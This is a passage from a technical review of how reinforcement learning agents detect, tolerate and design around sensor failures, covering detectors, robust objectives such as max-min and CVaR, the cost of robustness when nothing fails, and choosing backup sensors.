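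One detector tested by Mittag and colleagues predicts the next state from the current state and action. Over nine kinds of fault, it was the best of eight detectors at scoring faulty steps higher than normal ones, but it was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it gave to any normal step in a validation set, which prevents most false alarms but causes long delays. They added the sensor faults to recorded flights, so the agent never acted on the false readings. In a live test, the agent's mistakes might make a fault easier to notice, though perhaps too late.

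In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran live tests on a finished walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the robot's measured turning speed stopped it from walking in all 16 trials. Their detector is a simple model that imitates the policy. It splits each joint command into a regular gait and a correction, then splits the correction into contributions from each sensor. When corrections are unusual for that point in the stride, the detector flags the sensor that contributes most to them. The system then repairs that sensor's readings before they reach the policy.

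Without repair, the robot walked properly in 259 of 640 episodes with a faulty sensor. It walked properly in 382 with the detector, and in 451 when the researchers told the repair system which sensor was faulty. The detector raised an alarm in 454 of the faulty episodes and in none of the 64 episodes without a fault. A simpler detector that counted unusual readings never raised an alarm.

The typical alarm came 5.5 seconds after the fault started, the earliest the method allowed, because it first collects five seconds of data. A shorter wait might save more robots but cause more false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues do not report testing this.

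### Learning to recognise bad observations

In *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022) trained the agent itself, rather than a separate detector, to recognise bad observations. At each step, with a fixed probability, they disturbed the whole observation by blacking it out, repeating the previous one, adding random noise, or adding a small change designed to mislead the agent.

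One approach uses a network that turns each observation into a compact description and estimates whether the observation has been disturbed. It passes the descriptions and estimates for the last few observations to one of two smaller networks, one for disturbed observations and one for normal ones, which estimates the value of each action. During training, a label showing whether the observation was actually disturbed determines which smaller network is used, and the same label is used to train the disturbance estimate. After training, the agent has to choose between the two networks using its own estimate.

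*Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021), the longer version of the paper, gives scores for balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over the four kinds of disturbance. The target score was 195. The ordinary network also trained with disturbed observations, but without labels.

| Disturbed observations | Ordinary network | Network that estimates labels |
|---|---|---|
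| 0% | 195.1 | 195.1 |
| 10% | 115.0 | 195.1 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 195.1 |
| 30% | 32.3 | 195.0 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 168.2 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 113.1 |

The new network also reached the target on three other tasks: collecting bananas in a 3D world, landing a spacecraft, and balancing the pole from images. Another baseline repeated the last action it had chosen from an observation it classified as normal. It did well in some settings and badly in others.

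Performance depended both on detecting the disturbance and on how the network used the resulting label. One baseline only added an estimated label to an ordinary network's input. With random noise in 20% of observations, its labels were correct 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the new network, but it scored 147.7 while the new network scored 195.1. Training with true labels also helped; without them, the score fell to 135.1.

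The new network recognised every blackout, but when 20% of observations were frozen, only 90.8% of its labels were correct. A network that labelled every observation "normal" would already be right 80% of the time. If all the new network's errors were missed faults, it missed almost half of the frozen observations.

The agent also did worse on kinds of disturbance it had not trained with. An agent trained on blackouts scored 145.7 when observations froze, and one trained on frozen observations scored 147.1 with blackouts. Most of the disturbances were brief. In a test with longer ones, averaging 2.2 steps, the agent still scored 195.0. Yang and colleagues did not test a permanent failure, which in their setup would remove the whole observation.

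### Rejecting surprising observations

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes two methods that don't need examples of each fault. Both use a world model, which predicts a compact description $z$ of the current situation from the history $h$. The new observation $x$ then changes this prediction, and the size of the change measures the agent's surprise:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big].$$

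Here $p$ is the distribution before the observation, $q$ is the one after it, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are.

For an agent with several sensors, the method calculates the surprise from each sensor alone. It then masks the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination that gives the least surprise. With seven sensors, it checks 14 combinations instead of all 128. The model trains with random sensors hidden, so that a missing input does not itself cause much surprise.

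The researchers tested the new method on three navigation tasks with three cameras and on three driving tasks with up to five faulty inputs. At least one input always worked. They compared it with an ordinary agent, an agent trained on noisy images, and an agent that used the masked training of Peri and colleagues but could not detect which sensors had failed. In the driving tasks, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below as more inputs failed, while the new method generally kept the highest score. The paper shows these results only as graphs. Out-of-date images lowered every agent's score, probably because a recent image is close to what the model predicts.

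An agent with only one camera cannot switch to another sensor. The second method reconstructs each image with the world model and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average. The agent then acts on the model's prediction instead. When it accepts an image again, it resets its memory, because its predictions may have drifted from reality.

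In a four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher than the unmodified agent, an agent with a standard image filter, and an agent with a world model designed to ignore noise. Raising the share of damaged images generally hurt performance more than making the damage to each image more severe, which is consistent with predictions drifting during long gaps. The researchers also applied the idea to Cosmos, a model that generates video. With 75% of the input frames damaged, its average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but this test did not include a control task.

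They also compared two other ways of deciding which images to reject: a classifier trained to recognise random noise, and the surprise formula above. With three quarters of the images damaged, the agent using the classifier scored 572 under random noise but −578 under glare. The surprise-based agent scored 242 under noise and 100 under glare. Scores varied widely, but a detector trained on one kind of fault again seems to work well only when that fault occurs.

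### When the surprise is real

A large difference between predicted and actual observations can mean that a sensor has failed or that the world has changed, and the agent cannot tell which from the difference alone. For example, if a child runs into the road, the camera image will differ from what a driving agent's model predicted. An agent that rejects the image will drive as if the road were still empty. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses this same difference to detect real changes in the environment.

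The right response to an unexpected change in the camera images depends on its cause. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made one sudden change in the middle of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the success rates of 14 policies fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Some changes, such as different lighting or camera noise, leave the task the same, so the arm should carry on. If the target object moves, the arm has to change its plan. Moving the target or its destination lowered success by 21 to 52 points, even though these policies had no filter that rejected images. A filter would have to block noisy images but let through those that show the target or destination has moved.

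The method for several sensors could easily reject accurate readings of an unexpected event. An input that carries little information also causes little surprise, so the method may select it over the only camera that shows a child. A designer can list sensors that the agent must always use, but the agent will then keep using them after they fail.

The single-camera method is safer in this respect because its reconstruction test does not use the history and only checks whether the image looks like those from normal driving. An image of a familiar car suddenly cutting in should therefore pass. A clean frozen image should also pass, though the method's evaluation did not include frozen images. Something the model has never seen, such as an overturned truck, may fail the test for as long as it is in view. A test that compared each image with the model's prediction could catch a frozen image,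 but it might also keep rejecting a real change, because the model would keep predicting the old situation.

The researchers tested the method for several inputs on real changes only briefly, in the game Crafter. They turned the grass yellow or made harmless-looking creatures attack. Dropping surprising inputs improved the agent's scores, but this doesn't show that the agent recognised the new danger.

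Yang and colleagues' network never discards an observation. If it misclassifies a real change as a disturbance, the network it uses for disturbed observations still receives a description of the change. However, that second network may have learned to give the latest observation little weight, and none of the reported tests includes a sudden change in the task.

In Ziegler and colleagues' walking experiments, sudden pushes during fault-free episodes caused no false alarms. But a false alarm would affect the rest of the episode, because repairs last until it ends. If the flagged sensor normally varies a lot over a stride, the system replaces its readings with typical values, so the policy would not receive any real change in them. For sensors that vary less, the system subtracts a slowly updated estimate of the error. A sudden real change would still reach the policy at first, but if it lasted,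 the system would gradually subtract it too.

A second sensor can help the agent tell a fault from a real change. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a camera suddenly shows an obstacle, and that a camera fault and a real obstacle are equally likely. A range sensor detects real obstacles 90% of the time and gives a false detection 5% of the time. If it also detects something, the obstacle is real with probability 95%. If it doesn't, the probability is still about 10%, which is too high to keep driving at full speed. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* suggests that a car could pull over when it rejects its observations, which would be sensible whether the camera is broken or the obstacle is real.

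## What does robustness cost when nothing fails?

An agent that has prepared for sensor failure may earn less than an unprepared one while its sensors work, and most machines spend nearly all their time in that condition. The price of robustness for a policy $\pi$ is the nominal return it gives up,

$$V(s_0)-v^\pi(s_0),$$

where $V(s_0)$ is the best return any policy can get with every sensor working and $v^\pi(s_0)$ is this policy's return under the same conditions. In the ledge example, the max-min objective takes the corridor if the sensor can fail at any time. The price is therefore $8-5=3$ in every run without a failure.

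### Precaution, hedging and training

The 3-point loss in the ledge example comes from precaution, since the robot gives up the points while it knows that its sensor works.

An agent that can't tell whether a sensor has failed may also have to hedge. In the stuck-sensor example, the robot should take the corridor after five repeated readings, but a healthy sensor often repeats a reading five times too, so the robot would regularly give up the 3 points even though its sensor was working.

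Training for sensor failure also makes an agent perform worse when nothing fails, because its network has limited capacity and a limited number of episodes to learn from. The linear policy with two matching sensors, for example, can cope with the loss of either one only by acting less accurately when both work.

An agent that noticed every failure immediately, and had unlimited capacity and training, would lose reward only through precaution when nothing failed. It would never have to hedge, and it could learn a separate best response for each failure set. But it would still have to choose between the ledge and the corridor before knowing whether the sensor would fail. Even the loss from precaution disappears if a failure can happen only at the start, or if it does the same harm in every state, as in the one-number system with $a=0.8$.

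Better fault detection reduces the performance lost to hedging, and a larger network or longer training reduces the loss from limited capacity. Neither reduces the loss from keeping a robot away from a ledge in case its sensor fails later, even when the sensor is known to be working now.

### When precaution pays

If the sensor fails on the way with probability $p$, the ledge averages $8-54p$ points and the corridor $5-p$. Taking the corridor as a precaution therefore raises the average only when $p$ exceeds $3/53$, the exact value of the 5.7% threshold from the earlier sections. At $p=1\%$, the ledge averages 7.46 and the corridor 4.99, so the precaution loses about 2.5 points per trip. At $p=10\%$, it gains 2.3.

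The same calculation works for any precaution that costs $c$ when nothing fails and saves $d$ when something does. It raises the average return if

$$p>\frac{c}{c+d}.$$

In the ledge example, $c$ is 3 and $d$ is 50.

For random failures, $p$ depends on how long the robot is exposed. If the sensor fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the ledge is better on average for crossings of up to about 58 steps.

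### Objectives between the average and the worst case

A designer who finds the average too risky and max-min too cautious can choose from several objectives in between. Let $N(\pi)$ be a policy's nominal return and $W(\pi)$ its worst-case return. The ledge has $N=8$ and $W=-46$, and the corridor has $N=5$ and $W=4$.

| Objective | Formula | Takes the ledge only if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix | $\max_\pi\,(1-\kappa)N(\pi)+\kappa W(\pi)$ | $\kappa$ is below 5.7% |
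| Constraint on the worst case | $\max_\pi N(\pi)$ subject to $W(\pi)\ge m$ | $m$ is −46 or lower |
| Conditional value at risk | $\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$ | $p$ is below 0.28%, for $\alpha=5\%$ |
| Minimax regret | $\min_\pi\max_f\,[V_f-v_f^\pi]$ | Never |

The weight $\kappa$ in the mix acts like the probability of the worst case, so it has the same threshold as $p$. A designer who has no estimate of that probability can still choose $\kappa$ based on how cautious the agent should be.

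With a constraint, the designer instead sets the lowest acceptable worst-case return, $m$. No policy can meet a limit above 4. If the robot may choose its route at random, it can meet a limit of −1 by taking the ledge one time in ten, which raises its nominal return from 5 to 5.3. But each trip along the ledge is still just as dangerous, so a constraint on an average may not be what the designer wants.

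Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. If $X$ is the return of a single run, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max_z\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(z-X,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

If the failure probability is 1%, the robot falls in 0.5% of runs on the ledge. Those runs make up a tenth of the worst 5%, so with $\alpha=5\%$ the ledge's CVaR is $0.1(-100)+0.9(8)=-2.8$, compared with 4.8 in the corridor. The robot takes the corridor, although the ledge has the higher average. In this example, setting $\alpha$ to 5% has the same effect as making failures 20 times as likely. CVaR also counts bad luck after the failure, so as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, the ledge's score approaches −100, the return from a fall, whereas max-min gives it −46.

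Regret compares a policy's return with $V_f$, the return of the best policy chosen with scenario $f$ known in advance, where $f$ specifies whether and when the sensor fails. The corridor has a regret of 3 if nothing fails, and the ledge has a regret of 50 if the sensor fails on the way. Minimax regret therefore selects the corridor, as max-min does, but the two criteria differ when the ledge's worst case is only slightly worse than the corridor's. Suppose the robot fell only 4.6% of the time after losing its sensor on the ledge, for an average return of 3. Max-min would still select the corridor, giving up 3 points in normal runs to gain 1 in the worst case. Minimax regret would select the ledge, which would have a maximum regret of 1 instead of the corridor's 3.

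### Building the chance of failure into learning

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, apply a weighted mix at every step of learning. Their work concerns lost control, not lost sensors. With probability $\kappa$, an adversary takes over the agent's next action and picks the worst one. Where ordinary Q-learning assumes the best next action, their version moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward

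$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\kappa)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\kappa\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The agent doesn't need to experience attacks during training because the update already includes their effect. For any fixed $\kappa$, the estimates converge to the best values under the assumed attacks. As $\kappa$ shrinks to zero, they approach the estimates of ordinary Q-learning.

One of their tests is a small grid with puddles, in which one agent controls a robot's vertical movement and another its horizontal movement. Each move loses 1 point, and stepping in a puddle loses 100 and sends the robot back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With $\kappa=0.01$, the path still had six moves but kept farther from the puddles, so this precaution lost no points. With $\kappa=0.1$, the path had eight moves and lost 2 more points. Since $\kappa$ is the probability that the adversary takes over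 on each move, at $\kappa=0.1$ it takes over at least once in eight moves with probability 57%.

When Klima and colleagues attacked the finished policies, the modified Q-learning did best in the puddle grid at every attack rate from 0.1% to 20% per move. On a second task, walking along a cliff, it did only about as well as some of the standard methods, which they attribute to the small number of safe routes there. The new methods also scored higher than the standard ones over the first 100 training episodes, probably because the agents were still trying random actions, which were less dangerous on a path far from the edge.

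The designer has to guess $\kappa$, and a wrong guess can hurt performance. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, using a version of the puddle grid with a penalty of 1,000. When the two agents could communicate, training with $\kappa=0.01$ gave better results than the standard methods up to an attack rate of 5%. Training with $\kappa=0.1$ did so only from 10% upward, so an agent that expects too many attacks can do worse than one that expects none.

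The same idea would work for a permanent sensor failure that the agent notices. The post-failure value $G(s')$ replaces the minimum:

$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\kappa)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\kappa\,G(s')\Big].$$

If $\kappa$ is the true chance of failure at each step and the agent responds to the failure as well as $G$ assumes, the resulting policy has the highest average return. Mguni's stopping game uses the lower of the two values instead of this weighted average.

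### Measured costs for small disturbances

The most thorough measurements of how much robustness lowers performance when nothing fails come from work on attacks that change every reading slightly. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, which trains a second value network to estimate the return under attack. For each next state, the method finds the actions an attacker could make the policy choose and assumes the policy takes the worst one. The policy then learns to score well on both this estimate and the ordinary one, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

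They tested it on four Atari games. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, and the table gives scores under the strongest attack they tried. The last column applies the break-even formula to these scores to give the share of episodes an attacker would have to disturb for the robust agent to have the higher average score.

| Game | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | WocaR-RL, no attack | WocaR-RL, attacked | Break-even share |
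|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 0% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 102 | 1,220 | 754 | 12% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 4.7 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 27% |
| RoadRunner | 45,527 | 203 | 44,156 | 8,239 | 15% |

Without attacks, the robust agents' scores were at most 8% lower. The difference in RoadRunner is well within the variation between episodes. Even these small losses are worth accepting on average only if attacks are fairly common, because the robust agents still lose a lot of their score when attacked.

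In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) suggest that part of this drop in performance is avoidable. Their agent treats each reading as evidence about the true state, and gives more weight to states that an attacker would have good reason to disguise as the one it sees. Training then penalises actions that would earn less in those states than in the state the agent sees. The table gives average returns without an attack and under a trained attacker.

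| Robot | Ordinary agent | WocaR-RL | Belief-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 / 167 | 3,136 / 2,387 | 3,766 / 2,580 |
| Walker | 5,002 / 427 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,341 / 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −388 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,538 / 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620 / −121 | 5,421 / 2,779 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

The belief-based agent beat WocaR-RL on all four robots, with and without an attack. On Hopper, its nominal return was 9% lower than the ordinary agent's, while WocaR-RL's was 24% lower. On Walker, its nominal return was higher than the ordinary agent's. A drop in nominal return after robust training is therefore weak evidence that robustness required the drop.

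Caution appears to account for some of the reward that WocaR-RL loses in normal conditions. Liang and colleagues observed that their Walker lowered its body, and Belaire and colleagues found that WocaR-RL moved more steadily while the ordinary agent went for speed. A steadier gait makes the robot less likely to fall after a bad action.

These figures don't carry over directly to lost sensors, since a small disturbance leaves most of the information in place. WocaR-RL could still be adapted to lost sensors. With a budget of one lost sensor on Ant, the actions to consider are those the policy would take under each of the 106 masks, which a computer can work out without extra test episodes. But the method lets the attacker choose again at every step, so it would overestimate the harm from a permanent failure.

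### Measured costs for missing sensors

Training with missing sensors often does little harm to performance when no sensors fail. Peri and colleagues report that it slowed learning only slightly on most of their tasks, and it did not lower the agents' final scores in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), hiding random sensors made driving policies learn much faster but slightly lowered their final performance.

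*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports scores with and without sensor loss, although its system detects events and does not control anything. The scores are AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a real event above a non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With all eight sensors, the detector scored 1.000 whether or not its training included missing sensors. With four sensors lost, that training raised the score from 0.741 to 0.982. Because both versions scored perfectly with all sensors working, the test could easily miss a small drop in performance caused by the training.

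The method an agent uses to cope with missing readings can also lower its return when every sensor works. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues found that a policy without memory often scored highest in that case. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* tested simple controllers that ignore the sensors and repeat a fixed rhythm. When the sensors worked, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent did better than these controllers on most tasks.

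Training on unreliable readings can make a policy rely less on a sensor. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested robot-arm policies that receive depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance. Real depth cameras leave holes where they can't measure the distance. Policies trained on images with holes did no better when the researchers removed the holes. But when the images had holes at the real camera's rate, one policy trained only on complete images had a success rate 27 percentage points lower than a policy that had never used depth.

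The amount of sensor loss in training therefore matters. In the plasma tests of Sorokin and colleagues, a controller trained with a random 30% of its sensors missing had an average error of 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for one trained on the machine's exact set of broken sensors. The 0.7 cm difference comes from not knowing in advance which sensors would be broken. A controller trained with 50% missing had a slightly lower average error than the 30% one, at 3.9 cm, but lost the intended type of plasma shape on some targets. On this set of failures, the controller trained with 30% missing did not do measurably better than one trained with every sensor.

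The researchers did not report how these controllers compare when every sensor works, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance robustness sacrifices in that case. None of these studies isolates the performance an agent loses by guarding against a failure that hasn't happened yet. To measure that loss, a researcher would have to let sensors fail at the most damaging moment, then compare the agent's behaviour before the failure with that of an agent that expects no failure.

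### Should the agent plan for the worst?

One argument for max-min is that it needs only the returns after a failure, whereas the average needs a value for $p$, and designers rarely know how often sensors will fail. In the ledge example, 52 trips without a failure would be enough for the designer to be 95% confident that $p$ is below the break-even point of 5.7%. But if the penalty for a fall were 10,000 points instead of 100, the break-even point would drop to 0.06%, and the same confidence would take about 5,000 trips. The worse the possible outcome, the harder it is to show by testing that the failure is rare enough. Past trips also provide little reassurance about an attacker, who can wait until after the trial to disable a sensor.

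Another argument is that some losses are irreversible. At $p=1\%$, the ledge has the better average, but the robot falls on one trip in 200. Over 200 trips, it has a 63% chance of falling at least once. If a fall destroys the robot, it also loses the return from every later trip. The average can account for this if someone can estimate the loss and include it in the reward for a fall, which would then be lower than −100. When the loss includes injuries or deaths, a limit on the worst case may be easier to agree on than a reward value.

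The main objection to max-min is that it prepares for the worst case, however unlikely. If the sensor failed once in a million trips, the robot would give up about 3 million points to save 50. Belaire and colleagues call such methods overly conservative for this reason. In their tests on Pong, a simple max-min method scored 13 without an attack, while the ordinary agent scored 21. Under one of the attacks, the max-min method scored only 6, while the belief-based agent scored 21. A true max-min policy should do well under attack, so the low score probably reflects a poor approximation more than a fault in the objective.

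Supporters of max-min can answer that the designer is free to leave out failures that are too unlikely. A failure budget of one sensor, for example, excludes double failures. But the designer then still needs a rough idea of how likely each failure is, and the result depends sharply on the cutoff, because a borderline failure can determine the whole policy if it is included and has no effect if it is left out.

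For failures that happen by chance at a roughly known rate, average return with a realistic penalty for disasters seems the better objective, because it accounts for both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. The case for max-min is stronger when an attacker can choose when the failure happens, or when the rate is unknown and the damage can't be undone. Even then, a constraint on the worst case may be enough. For example, if the robot could survive a worst-case return of 0, it could take the fastest route that guaranteed at least 0, whereas max-min would give up more speed for a safety margin the robot didn't need.

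## When is a backup sensor better than a more robust policy?

A backup sensor is better when the agent can't do without a reading and the sensor and its backup are unlikely to fail together. If the other sensors already provide enough information, training the policy to use them may work almost as well and needs no new hardware. If a single cause can disable both the sensor and its backup, precaution may be worth more than the backup.

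Training and precaution change how the agent acts, while a backup sensor makes the agent less likely to lose the reading. Backups add expense, weight and power use, so a designer usually has to choose which sensors to duplicate.

### Choosing backups under a budget

Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024) keep the trained policy fixed in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*. At the start of each episode, sensor $i$ fails with probability $d_i$ and outputs only zeros for the rest of the episode. A backup for that sensor costs $c_i$, and the total cost of backups must not exceed $C$. With a backup, the agent loses the reading only if both copies fail, so the probability of losing it falls from $d_i$ to $d_i^2$, for example from 20% to 4%.

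The goal is to find the set of backups with the highest expected return. Measuring that return directly would require testing the policy with every possible set of lost sensors, and $n$ sensors have $2^n$ such sets. The researchers' method, SensorOpt, considers only episodes in which at most two sensors drop out. It measures the average return with nothing missing, $\hat R_0$, with each single sensor missing, $\hat R_i$, and with each pair missing, $\hat R_{ij}$. It then weights these by their probabilities:

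$$\hat R(d)=\frac{P_0\hat R_0+\sum_iP_i\hat R_i+\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}\hat R_{ij}}{P_0+\sum_iP_i+\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability that no sensor fails, $P_i$ that only sensor $i$ fails, and $P_{ij}$ that only sensors $i$ and $j$ fail. The approximation is good when failures are rare. But with 17 sensors that each fail 10% of the time, three or more fail in 24% of episodes. The formula ignores those episodes, so it probably overestimates the return.

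To find the gain from one backup, $\Delta_i$, the method replaces $d_i$ with $d_i^2$ and measures the rise in $\hat R$. The gain from two backups usually differs from the sum of their separate gains by an amount $\Delta_{ij}$. Suppose two sensors each fail 10% of the time, and the agent earns 10 if it has the readings it needs and 0 otherwise. If either reading is enough, the first backup adds 0.09 to the expected reward and the second adds only 0.009. If the agent needs both readings, the first adds 0.81 and the second 0.89.

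With $x_i=1$ for each sensor that gets a backup and $x_i=0$ for the rest, the method looks for the largest value of

$$\sum_i x_i\Delta_i+\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\Delta_{ij}$$

within the budget. It enforces the budget by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of any overspending. This makes the task a quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation problem, a standard form for which many solvers exist. The researchers use Tabu Search, which moves step by step to better solutions while avoiding recent ones. They also prove that choosing the best backups is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

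A sensor's failure rate alone doesn't determine whether it should have a backup. In an example by Nüßlein and colleagues, four sensors fail with probabilities of 10%, 5%, 7% and 3%, and their backups cost 10, 5, 3 and 4. The solution adds backups for the second and fourth sensors, at a total cost of 9, but not for the two that fail most often.

### Results on nine tasks

The researchers tested the method on eight standard simulated tasks and on a robot arm that lifts a cube. For each task, they drew ten sets of failure probabilities, costs and budgets at random. The table gives average returns. The column for a backup on every sensor shows the return without a budget limit, because that many backups would exceed the budget.

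| Task | No backups | Chosen backups | Backup for every sensor | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 424.0 | 493.3 | 498.7 | 93% |
| Acrobot | −91.38 | −86.73 | −83.01 | 56% |
| LunarLander | 200.1 | 241.5 | 249.5 | 84% |
| Hopper | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 | 56% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,119 | 9,643 | 10,711 | 59% |
| Walker2D | 2,402 | 3,388 | 4,097 | 58% |
| BipedalWalker | 160.2 | 215.5 | 273.0 | 49% |
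| Swimmer | 272.6 | 329.6 | 341.7 | 82% |
| Robot arm | 22.27 | 29.41 | 30.41 | 88% |

On the first four tasks, the researchers could also check every combination of backups, and SensorOpt had found the best one. They did not compare it with a simpler rule, such as buying the backups with the largest gain per unit of cost, so it is unclear how much the terms for pairs matter.

The method could also miss a rare disaster. It tests each case twice, then keeps testing the case whose average changed most with its latest result. On five tasks, this gave better estimates than dividing the episodes equally. But if the first two results are identical, the change is zero and the method may never test that case again. A robot that loses its position sensor on the ledge gets 8 half the time, so there is a 25% chance that both tests return 8 and losing the sensor looks harmless.

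The most important limitation for comparing the two remedies is that the policy stays fixed. Training might avoid part of Hopper's loss without backups, but the study doesn't measure how much. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) treats a related problem in which the choice of policy depends on the choice of sensors. In one example, there are four location sensors along a line and a budget to switch on two. Switching on the two on one side of the goal is best, because the agent can then tell which side it is on. The example doesn't cover sensor failure.

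### A second position sensor on the ledge

Suppose the robot's position sensor fails on 10% of trips, always after the robot has chosen its route. The ledge then averages $8-54(0.1)=2.6$ and the corridor 4.9. A second sensor that fails independently reduces the chance of losing both to 1%, which makes the ledge better than the corridor.

If both sensors also depend on one power supply that fails on 6% of trips, the chance of losing the position is $0.06+0.94(0.01)=6.9\%$. This is above the 5.7% break-even point, so the corridor is better again.

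| Position sensing | Chance of losing position | Ledge, average | Corridor, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Two independent sensors | 1% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Two sensors, shared supply | 6.9% | 4.3 | 4.9 |

If the sensors fail independently, a backup sensor is better than a more robust policy. A robot with one sensor can raise its average from 2.6 to 4.9 points per trip by changing its route, while one that stays on the ledge with a backup averages 7.5. The backup is worth buying if its cost is equivalent to less than about 2.6 points per trip, the difference between 7.5 and 4.9.

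When the sensors share a supply, a more cautious policy is better than a backup sensor. A robot with one sensor loses its position on 15.4% of trips, through either sensor or supply failure, and averages 4.8 if it takes the corridor. A robot with a backup sensor averages only 4.3 if it takes the ledge. Adding more sensors to the same supply can't make the ledge the better choice, because the supply alone fails more often than the break-even rate. Giving each of the two sensors its own supply reduces the chance of losing both to 2.4% and raises the ledge's average to 6.7.

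A designer should also reconsider the policy after choosing the backups, because assuming a fixed route gives the wrong value for a backup. An independent backup appears to be worth 4.9 points per trip if the robot always takes the ledge, and 0.09 if it always takes the corridor. The actual gain is 2.6 for a robot that chooses the better route each time.

### How often do sensors fail together?

Reliability engineers describe shared causes with a number called the beta factor, $\beta$. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, define it as the share of one component's failures that also disable its twin. If each sensor fails with probability $p$, the chance of losing both is roughly

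$$\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2.$$

The model of group failures with shared switches, which the section on memory used, represents the same kind of dependence over time.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they found 112 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, 32 of which belonged to events with a shared cause. The researchers suggest a $\beta$ of 15% for such instruments, compared with 6% in an earlier handbook. This is lower than 32 out of 112 (29%), probably because an event that affects several instruments need not disable both instruments in a given pair.

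At $p=10\%$ and $\beta=15\%$, the chance of losing both sensors is about 2.2%, compared with 1% if they failed independently, and the ledge is still better. Shared causes matter more when each sensor is very reliable. At $p=0.1\%$, independent sensors would fail together once in a million trips, but with $\beta=15\%$ they fail together about 150 times in a million. The power supply in the ledge example is an extreme case, since it causes 39% of each sensor's failures. The field data come from industrial plants, so the right $\beta$ for a robot could be quite different.

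Hauge and colleagues list poor design, corrosion, climate and maintenance mistakes among the causes of correlated failures. Two identical sensors in the same place are exposed to all of these, and testing each sensor separately can't reveal them. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for sensor failures, disturbs one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures to future work.

With a backup, the agent also has to know which sensor to trust. If two sensors disagree, the agent knows that one is wrong but may not know which. With three, it can follow the majority, but only while at least two of them work. Ottermo and colleagues therefore double $\beta$ for majority voting among three sensors, and halve it when one working sensor out of three is enough. At $p=10\%$ and $\beta=15\%$, majority voting fails about 5% of the time, more than twice as often as a pair of sensors whose failures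 the agent can detect.

Finally, a backup may have failed before the robot needs it. Suppose the operator checks the main sensor before every trip but never checks the backup, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing on each trip. By the eighth trip, the chance that both have failed is 5.7%, just above the break-even point, so the corridor is the better route again.

### Averages and worst cases count a backup differently

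A backup makes losing a reading less likely, and any such reduction changes the average return. The max-min objective of Stahlhofen and colleagues does not use probabilities, so every failure set within the budget $k$ counts, however unlikely.

The table applies both ways of counting to the ledge, with the power supply counted as a component that can fail.

| Position sensing | Average return | Worst case, $k=1$ | Worst case, $k=2$ |
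|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2.6 | −46 | −46 |
| Two independent sensors | 7.5 | 8 | −46 |
| Two sensors, shared supply | 4.3 | −46 | −46 |

An independent backup removes the danger completely when the failure budget is one, and the max-min choice changes from the corridor to the ledge. With a budget of two, the adversary can remove both sensors, so the backup makes no difference, even if the chance of losing both is one in a billion. To guarantee a reading against $k$ failures, the designer needs $k+1$ copies that no shared part can disable.

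The average and worst-case objectives can also favour different backups. Suppose an agent earns 1,100 with all its sensors, 1,000 without the first sensor and 100 without the second. The first fails 10% of the time and the second 0.1%. A backup for the first raises the average by about 9 points, and a backup for the second raises it by about 1. But only a backup for the second improves the worst case with $k=1$, from 100 to 1,000.

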